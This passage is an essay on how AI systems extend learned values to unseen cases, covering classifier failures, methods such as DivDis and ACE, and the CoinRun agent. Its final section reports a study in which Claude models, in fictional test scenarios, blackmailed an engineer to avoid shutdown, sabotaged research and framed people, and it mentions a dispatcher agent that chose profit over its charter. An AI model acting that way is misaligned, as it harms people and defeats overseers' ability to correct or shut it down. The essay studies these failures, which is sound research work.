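Language models can have the same trouble with a description. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was clearly human. It recounted the original story but did not recognize that the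 "fellow" was a plucked chicken.

Armstrong concludes that current models are poor at noticing when a description leaves out what matters. One misleading prompt is weak evidence for that. Either way, Claude's answer doesn't show that its values are bad, because someone who believed the fellow was a man should have defended him.

His broader argument is a stronger objection to the first condition. He points out that choosing which features to mention can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal. Judging which features are central is therefore part of applying a value, so recognition and judgment can't be fully separated. A researcher can still separate them well enough for a test by asking again with the word "chicken" included. If the verdict changes, the original mistake was one of recognition.

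If the second condition fails, the model may only be repeating what it learned in training. The network that called 30% of cats "objects" had learned to do so from wrong labels. Similarly, a robot trained on examples in which children's refusals were always respected would be following those examples. We would learn about the trainers' values or carelessness, but little about how the robot extends a value on its own.

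Taken literally, the second condition is too easy to meet, because any new case differs from all earlier ones in some respect. Daniel Filan raised this with Armstrong in a 2022 interview on episode 18 of his podcast, AXRP. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so Filan's past behavior fits both "Filan wants a high bank balance" and "Filan wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that". Armstrong answered that we should ignore reversals that no evidence points to, as scientists do with similar puzzles about induction. Human values don't seem to flip like that, and people would say no if asked whether they wanted theirs to.

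That seems right, but it brings human judgment into the second condition too, because "open" has to mean open between rules that somebody could seriously intend. Armstrong adds that the new cases help show which rules are worth separating. In a picture of two stacked zeros, every curve of either digit could serve as a feature. If new pictures show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits, but a different distinction is useful if they show half-digits in odd combinations.

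The third condition excludes errors that follow no discernible pattern. If a robot sometimes puts the child's pill away and sometimes forces it on her, with no discernible policy on children's refusals, an observer can't use this behavior to predict what it would do with a teenager or an adult with dementia. Those predictions are the reason for studying the failure.

### Facts and judgments

The fourth condition needs the most defense, because people choose the meaning of every label. A grooming salon and a kennel club can correctly give the same photographs different labels. But once a doctor defines "collapsed lung" as air around the lung, a CT scan can usually show whether a patient has one. Even if the robot had exact information about the child's age, temperature and understanding of bacteria, someone would still have to decide how much her refusal counts. So a rough test is whether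 people who knew everything about the object would still have a decision to make.

In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong explains why this matters. A system can test its model of the world against what it observes, and can even drop concepts such as "human" or "money" if it predicts better without them. It can't test its values this way, and nobody wants it to drop "human" from its values because the concept has stopped being useful for prediction. Further learning is therefore likely to expose a factual mistake, but a mistaken extension of a value could survive any amount of learning because no observation contradicts it.

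Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, can also accept the condition if they agree that no measurement of the object will reveal those facts.

During training, however, the distinction makes no difference to the network, because the labels don't indicate whether a scanner or a committee produced them. A failure that meets only the first three conditions can therefore still show how networks choose between rules that fit the same examples, but it can't help anyone decide which rule a system *should* have chosen for a value.

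### Applying the conditions

| Case | Can it recognize the subclass? | Did training leave the label open? | Do errors follow a rival rule? | What settles the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle hip fractures | Probably not | No | No evidence | A medical fact |
| Degenerative joint disease | Not tested | No, and many labels were wrong | No evidence | Partly a judgment about what to report |
| Collapsed lungs without drains | Mostly, in a similar network | Only if training contained no such cases | Yes, in similar networks | A medical fact |
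| Blond men in CelebA | Yes | No, some pictures contradicted the rule | Yes, incompletely | Mostly a fact about hair |
| Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fact about the bird |
| New subclasses in Living-17 | Partly | Yes | Not tested | Mostly facts about animals |
| Yellow gem or red line | Partly, since lines were often invisible | Yes | Yes, roughly | What the designers want |
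| Ship dispatcher rewarded on ambiguous tasks | Probably | Yes | Yes, it mostly chose profit | What the developers want |

People most often cite the chest-drain case. Franklin and colleagues use it, alongside the agent that ran past the coin, to illustrate how a classifier can learn the wrong feature. It meets the first and third conditions fairly well, and would also meet the second if every collapsed lung in training had a drain. It would then be good evidence about how networks learn rules, like the birds, but a doctor could still correct the classifier by looking at a scan.

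Whether a joint with degenerative disease counts as "abnormal" depends partly on the purpose of the radiologist's report, so this subclass is closer to a question of values than it seems. But its labels are contradictory, so it can't serve as good evidence of how values will generalize.

No image failure in the table meets all four conditions. The ship dispatcher comes closest, but the value in that case was a charter invented for the experiment that doesn't matter to anyone outside it.

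### When people agree on the extension

Sometimes an old concept extends to new cases in one obvious way. Armstrong's example in AXRP is a car painted a new color, which is still a car. Other times, there are several ways to extend the concept. The everyday idea of temperature led both to the quantity physicists use and to the study of how hot or cold things feel, and neither is a mistaken version of the other.

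He finds the same variety in morality. He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is mostly clear. People fight hardest over rights where that line is unclear, as with embryos. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, human rights would be a much messier idea.

The child's antibiotic is an easy case. Hardly anyone thinks a five-year-old's refusal should be final, so an observer can say that the robot got it wrong. Reasonable people disagree about whether a sixteen-year-old's refusal of chemotherapy should be final. An observer can still report which rule the robot follows there, but calling it an error means taking a side.

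Armstrong has constructed cases to be hard in this way. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive that serves its shareholders by legal but manipulative means, including making teddies grown from human brain tissue. He says he could decide for or against the AI, depending on the circumstances, and invites readers with firmer views to adjust the story until they are unsure too. *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) lists cases that may become real, such as imperfect computer copies of human minds, hive minds, and human-like minds created with inhuman preferences. A system's confident verdict on any of these cases would be evidence about its values, but would not show that they had generalized badly.

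Some extensions are better than others, even when people disagree about them. Armstrong argues that there may be no single best way to apply the phrase "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human" in a strange situation, but that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. Similarly, people dispute how much the sixteen-year-old's refusal should count, but almost nobody thinks the robot should lie to her about what the drug is.

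Google DeepMind (2020) suggests looking for principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept, and describes three ways to find them. The first is to look for overlap between existing moral beliefs, where it considers human rights especially promising. The second is the veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing what their own position in society will be. The third is social choice, which combines individual views through a procedure such as voting. All three are sensible, but overlap is most helpful where people already agree. Nearly everyone accepts that humans have rights, but that doesn't settle whether an embryo or a copied mind has them, and unseen subclasses are often cases like these.

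People may also come to agree with an extrapolation only later. Armstrong's favorite successful extrapolation is the one from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He sees a relatively straight line between the two, although the result was far from what the phrase's writers intended. A system that matched the judgment of its trainers in 1776 would have denied women the vote. So "what people judge" could mean what they judge now or what they would come to judge, and an evaluation of a system's values has to specify which.

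### Is there a correct way to generalize?

Some people object to the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the examples have one natural continuation, which the model missed. In their view, the model has often only done something its developers dislike.

The usual reply to this objection is that programmers routinely say their code did the wrong thing when it does something they didn't intend. That is a fair defense if the developers' intentions cover the case. The care robot's developers never mentioned children, but they would say at once what they had wanted. For the brain-tissue teddies, the developers may not have intended anything in particular. The objection seems right in that case, and "it extended the value this way" is a better description than "it misgeneralized".

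People may also be unable to tell whether a system extends values *well*. One commenter on *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong's announcement of the company, didn't know what extending values well would mean, beyond winning. The commenter added that humans have mostly shown this skill among similar humans, where they benefit from cooperating and sharing values.

Replying to someone else in the same discussion, Armstrong compared the problem to planning a moon landing in 1968. NASA couldn't test the whole mission in advance, but it could point to the parts it had solved. For values, he would want strong theory, failed attempts to break the method, and an AI that successfully runs a school from a list of moral principles. But someone has to judge whether the school is run well, so his tests work best where people already agree on what counts as doing well.

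### A wrong concept or a mixture of goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks "goal misgeneralization" conflates two problems that have different solutions. Either problem can produce an AI that seemed to be trying to make people happy during training.

In one, the AI pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but differs in edge cases. Once it is powerful enough to bring those cases about, it might keep people in cells and pump them full of opioids. In the other, the AI had several goals, none of them happiness, that happened to balance out in training so that they looked like concern for happiness. New circumstances then upset the balance. Soares compares this with humans and evolution. Our ancestors' desires led them to have children, but they had no concept of genetic fitness to extend wrongly when condoms came along.

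To fix the first problem, we have to make the AI's concept match the intended one, even in extreme cases, and to fix the second we have to make the AI care about one thing in particular.

Subclass failures mostly resemble the first problem. The classifier draws the boundary of its one label in the wrong place, and the care robot's rule about refusals covers too many people. Such failures tell us little about whether an agent's apparent concern for happiness is really a balance of other goals.

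The resemblance isn't perfect. The Waterbirds network added a score for the bird to a score for the background, and the two agreed in training. This was a small balance of considerations, and an unfamiliar background upset it. Because the bird score was the right one, changing the weights was enough to repair the network. In Soares's second problem, the goals need not include the one the designers wanted, and then no reweighting would produce it. His two problems therefore differ in more than degree, even though a mixture of goals is also a wrong goal.

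### Knowing and caring

An agent can understand what a concept covers without acting accordingly. This can't happen with a classifier, because applying the label "dog" is all it does about dogs. Soares notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging people in cells shouldn't count as making them happy. The difficulty is getting a system to act on that understanding. Armstrong agrees, writing in *Value generalisation 2* that deducing the values we would have wanted does no good if the AI follows different ones.

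The most serious limit on evidence from classifiers is that a model might have the right concept and not act on it. A language model might sort a thousand strange cases into "harmful" and "harmless" exactly as people would, and still act on some other consideration when it has a job to do. In a small example of this, the ship dispatcher quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the profitable ship.

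*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful. It accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that AI systems plausibly acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to structure their motives. Humans didn't have the concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution couldn't have built their motives around it. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. How much early acquisition raises the chance of good motives is an empirical question, and the dispatcher shows that having the concept first isn't always enough.

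A classifier's failures are therefore stronger evidence about agents than its successes. If a system's only concept of a person leaves out children, it can't reliably act on the intended value, however well motivated it is. But having a concept that includes children doesn't show that the system is motivated to act on that value.

Classifiers matter more directly when developers use them to train agents. When a classifier that scores conduct as harmful or harmless supplies the reward, its mistakes about an unseen subclass become part of what the agent learns to do. If the classifier was trained only on cases with adult victims and underweights harm to children, the agent can earn a high reward for conduct that hurts children.

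## Does the diagnosis change the remedy?

A developer whose classifier labels Dalmatians as cats could enlarge the network, correct the training labels, or train it on pictures in which body shape and coat pattern vary independently, and each remedy suits a different cause.

| Cause of the failure | Remedy that suits it | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Better features, a larger network or more examples of the subclass | Telling the network which rule is right, since it can't apply that rule |
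| Label error | Corrected labels | A larger network, which may copy the wrong labels more faithfully |
| Underspecification | Information that separates the rules, such as a few labeled exceptions | More examples of the familiar kinds, since every rule fits them |

If the developer can label a thousand Dalmatians, the diagnosis hardly matters, because the pictures will help both a network that couldn't recognize the breed and one that was relying on coat. The diagnosis matters when labels are scarce or nobody knows which breed will turn up next. A network that was relying on coat may need only a few exceptions to start relying on body shape instead, and it should then get greyhounds right too. If the network couldn't make out a dog under the spots, it may need many Dalmatians and learn nothing about greyhounds from them.

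### When more ability makes things worse

The wrong remedy can also do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues this for an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action, and the reward model estimates how much reward each state brings. The agent uses them to predict and score the results of various action sequences, then picks the best sequence. A better transition model should make the agent less likely to make mistakes in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. In the game with keys and chests, a planner that overvalued keys would collect even more useless ones if its predictions improved.

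The paper presents this only as a possibility, and sometimes the opposite happens. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) placed the coin at random in *CoinRun* and found that a crude policy of always moving right got it in 55.50% of levels. A trained agent that also ignored the coin got it in 59.13%, plausibly because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent's extra skill at pursuing the wrong goal slightly raised its score on the intended one. The harm from extra skill depends on how strongly the two goals conflict.

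A classifier's nearest equivalent to a transition model is its ability to detect the shortcut. Suppose a network sorts by coat but misreads one coat in five. It will label 20% of Dalmatians "dog" by accident. If better training reduces the misreadings to one in fifty, it will label only 2% of Dalmatians correctly.

Making a network larger can have a similar effect. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. The widest ones misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower. The wide networks could follow the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, whereas the narrow one couldn't memorize the training pictures and had to find patterns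 that also worked for blond men. In synthetic data, the larger models did best once the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise.

This parallels the planner less closely than it seems to. The extra capacity let the networks keep the shortcut while memorizing the training examples that broke it, rather than making them better at following it. The effect also requires such exceptions, and an unseen subclass supplies none. And without the extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size did badly on them. Still, the remedy that worked was nearly the opposite of the usual one for inability. Discarding more than 95% of the data to balance the groups let large models do about as well as small ones.

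### Several rules from the same labels

Ordinary training returns one rule even when many fit. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis that finds several and then picks one. Their running example is a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand. DivDis also needs unlabeled pictures from the new setting, some of them showing cows on sand or camels on grass. It works as follows:

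1. The network has shared layers that compute features, followed by several output layers, or heads. Each head learns to label the training pictures correctly.
2. At the same time, a penalty pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabeled pictures.
3. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right.

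Training minimizes this loss, where fᵢ is head i:

Σ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_xent is the usual penalty for errors on the training pictures. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled pictures, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. L_reg keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix, which prevents a head from labeling every new picture a cow. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

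Independence works better here than simple disagreement. Suppose half the new pictures show cows, and half the pictures of each animal have grass. Two heads that both classify by background in the same way always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one of them reverses its answers, they always disagree, but both still classify by background and their mutual information is still 1 bit. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background agree on half the pictures, and knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is 0.

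On a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched in training, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training. An ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, so training networks separately didn't produce enough variety. DivDis with only 4 labels from the new setting beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels. On tissue images from a hospital absent from training, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods tested.

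Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how many labels a developer needs to choose among N heads. If the best head's error rate is lower than the next best's by Δ, then this many randomly chosen labels identify it with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

With two heads, a 50-point difference and 95% confidence, m is about 35 labels. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the labels are used only to choose between rules the heads have already learned. Labeling pictures on which the heads disagree requires even fewer labels, and in one experiment a single label was enough.

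DivDis helped much less with detecting collapsed lungs. The AUC for patients without a chest drain rose from 0.717 to 0.737, while the AUC for those with one stayed at about 0.90. This is only weak further evidence that some of these failures come from inability, because DivDis may have failed to find the right rule.

### Happy faces and sad words

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a benchmark called HappyFaces for this kind of method. In the labeled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabeled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word, without being told that these are the two features.

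The *mix rate* is the share of unlabeled pictures in which word and expression conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because fewer pictures separate the two rules. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a balanced set. If both go by the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, so a pair can score 0.75 without using the expression. Aligned AI compared its own method, which was unpublished at the time, with DivDis, which works best at a mix rate near 50%. The best result Aligned AI reported was 0.925, at a mix rate of 10%.

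One commenter objected that this looks more like clustering than generalizing to new situations. An algorithm could sort the unlabeled pictures into four groups, match two of them to the labeled pictures, and give the remaining two opposite labels in both possible ways. The objection is largely right about the benchmark, because its new cases fall into two distinct groups and the algorithm sees many examples of each before it has to answer. It applies less to a robot that encounters a child for the first time, because the robot has no collection of earlier examples to cluster.

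Two unfamiliar groups and two labels allow four rules, but the commenter's recipe also leaves out two of them, "happy only if both the face and the word are happy" and "happy if either is". A person's answer about one smiling face marked "SAD" would rule out only two of the four. One answer is enough only if the method has already narrowed the choice to the face rule and the word rule. The independence penalty in DivDis narrows it this way on a balanced set, because those are the only two of the four rules that are independent of each other.

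### Does the right rule turn up?

Later work has mostly examined how far these methods depend on favorable conditions. D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree*, trains models to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible on the new data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with DivDis. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong on the unlabeled pictures, and DivDis did best when the shortcut was right half the time. With other mixtures, each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy.

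The choice of network also mattered. With the second-best choice of design and pretraining, DivDis scored only 49.4% on the worst Waterbirds group, and using up to five heads instead of two made no meaningful difference. In a test of D-BAT, a simple network scored 89.2% and a ResNet 56.7%. When the researchers changed only the unlabeled pictures, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%.

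Benoit and colleagues also prove that variety among the rules guarantees very little by itself. With 1,024 new pictures, for example, there can be 2,047 rules that all fit the training data, any two of which disagree on at least half of the new pictures, and still none labels more than half correctly. The successful methods therefore depend on networks already tending to learn features people care about. If none of the heads has learned the intended rule, these methods cannot select it.

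*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adapts to the mix rate. The user states a minimum share of new pictures on which the rules should conflict. If there are 1,000 unlabeled pictures and the minimum is 10%, ACE finds the 100 on which its two heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those, but does not train them to disagree on the other 900. Across six collections, ACE outperformed DivDis and D-BAT at a mix rate of 10% when the stated minimum was also 10%. With a stated minimum of 50%, it did poorly whenever the real rate was lower.

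The user still has to know roughly how often the rules conflict, and the procedure for estimating this used a threshold that the researchers chose by looking at test results. They also acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. Newer methods can generate alternatives with less computation. *DIVERSE*, for instance, adjusts a pretrained network, without retraining it, to produce equally accurate models that make different predictions. But having more rules to choose from doesn't make it easier to recognize the intended one.

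### Back to the coin

Armstrong and colleagues applied an earlier, proprietary version of ACE to CoinRun. After the usual training, they let an agent explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin moved. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person looked at one high-scoring picture for each function and chose the one for the coin, which provided one bit of information. The agent then trained in the new levels for another 100,000 steps with that function as its reward.

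The agent that asked got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 65.42% for a "prudent" version that pursued both candidates without asking anyone. The asking agent's behavior in at least one level is better evidence of a changed goal than its score. It turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

The paper's title says that this solves goal misgeneralization, which is too strong. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the researchers tested it in only one game. They don't report how an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels would have done, so the misses could come from monsters, lava or an imperfect idea of the coin. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't get.

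Adding ordinary variety to training is a strong alternative to ACE. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal, and Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get them wherever they were. But this works only if the developers think to move the coin beforehand, whereas ACE used levels that the agent came across later.

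### What one answer can settle

Suppose a network has one head that classifies animals by body shape and another that classifies them by coat, and it queries a person about a picture of a Dalmatian. Her answer, "dog", selects the body head, which should then also be right about greyhounds and Selkirk Rexes, even though she wasn't asked about them. If no part of the network encodes body shape, the same answer provides only a label for that picture, because one bit can't convey what a dog's body looks like.

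As with last-layer retraining, a developer can test the network on other breeds to see whether the person's answer brought out an ability it already had or only taught it about spots. The person also has to answer correctly, since a radiologist who habitually leaves out joint disease would choose the head that does the same.

A network also needs some ability to identify which examples would be useful to label. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested networks that were given labels for the pictures they were least confident about. On Waterbirds, pretrained networks mostly selected birds on the wrong background, and they needed a fifth as many labels as networks that received labels for random pictures. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from selecting their own pictures, and sometimes did worse. Bird and background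 were much easier to separate in the pretrained networks' features. This probably explains the difference, because a network that can't tell the two apart can't detect when they conflict.

### Teaching the reasons

With a language model, developers can also separate the rules by explaining why one of them is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior or whether the behavior had spread from other training. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tools, while in the scenarios the model used tools to act on its own. Acting with tools was thus close to an unseen subclass.

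They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
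| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | – | 19% |

The assistant behaved well in all of the similar scenarios, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from how it responded. The result was similar when the sets had equal numbers of transcripts. But the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the assistant's reasons, because the researchers got the better responses by instructing the model to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. Those instructions may have changed what it did as well as how it explained itself.

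In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, yet training on them still carried over to situations in which the model acts for itself. Training directly on the test-like scenarios seems to generalize less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

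These gains could come from a better-specified value or from better ethical reasoning, which is an ability. Several details suggest that much of this ability was already present. Claude Sonnet 4 itself produced the good advice when given extra instructions and the relevant part of the constitution. Only the prompt had changed, so this is evidence of capability by Shah and colleagues' standard. In one published example, a model wrote that its plan could be considered blackmail, then gave its goal as the justification. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved better in the research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it was called Claude than when it had another name, and a name shouldn't affect a model's ability to tell right from wrong.

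But the design can't separate the two explanations. Advising users on dilemmas gives a model practice in ethical reasoning and also shows it which principles to apply. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. The researchers didn't report whether the original model could judge the same scenarios correctly as an outside observer, which would have been a simple check on its ability.

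Anthropic's experiments used only one constitution. A stronger test would pair the same demonstrations with different reasons, as *Model Spec Midtraining* did with its cheese preferences. If the reasons merely improved a model's ethical reasoning, two sets that favored different values should change its behavior in much the same way, whereas if they specified the value, its behavior should follow whichever set it was trained on.
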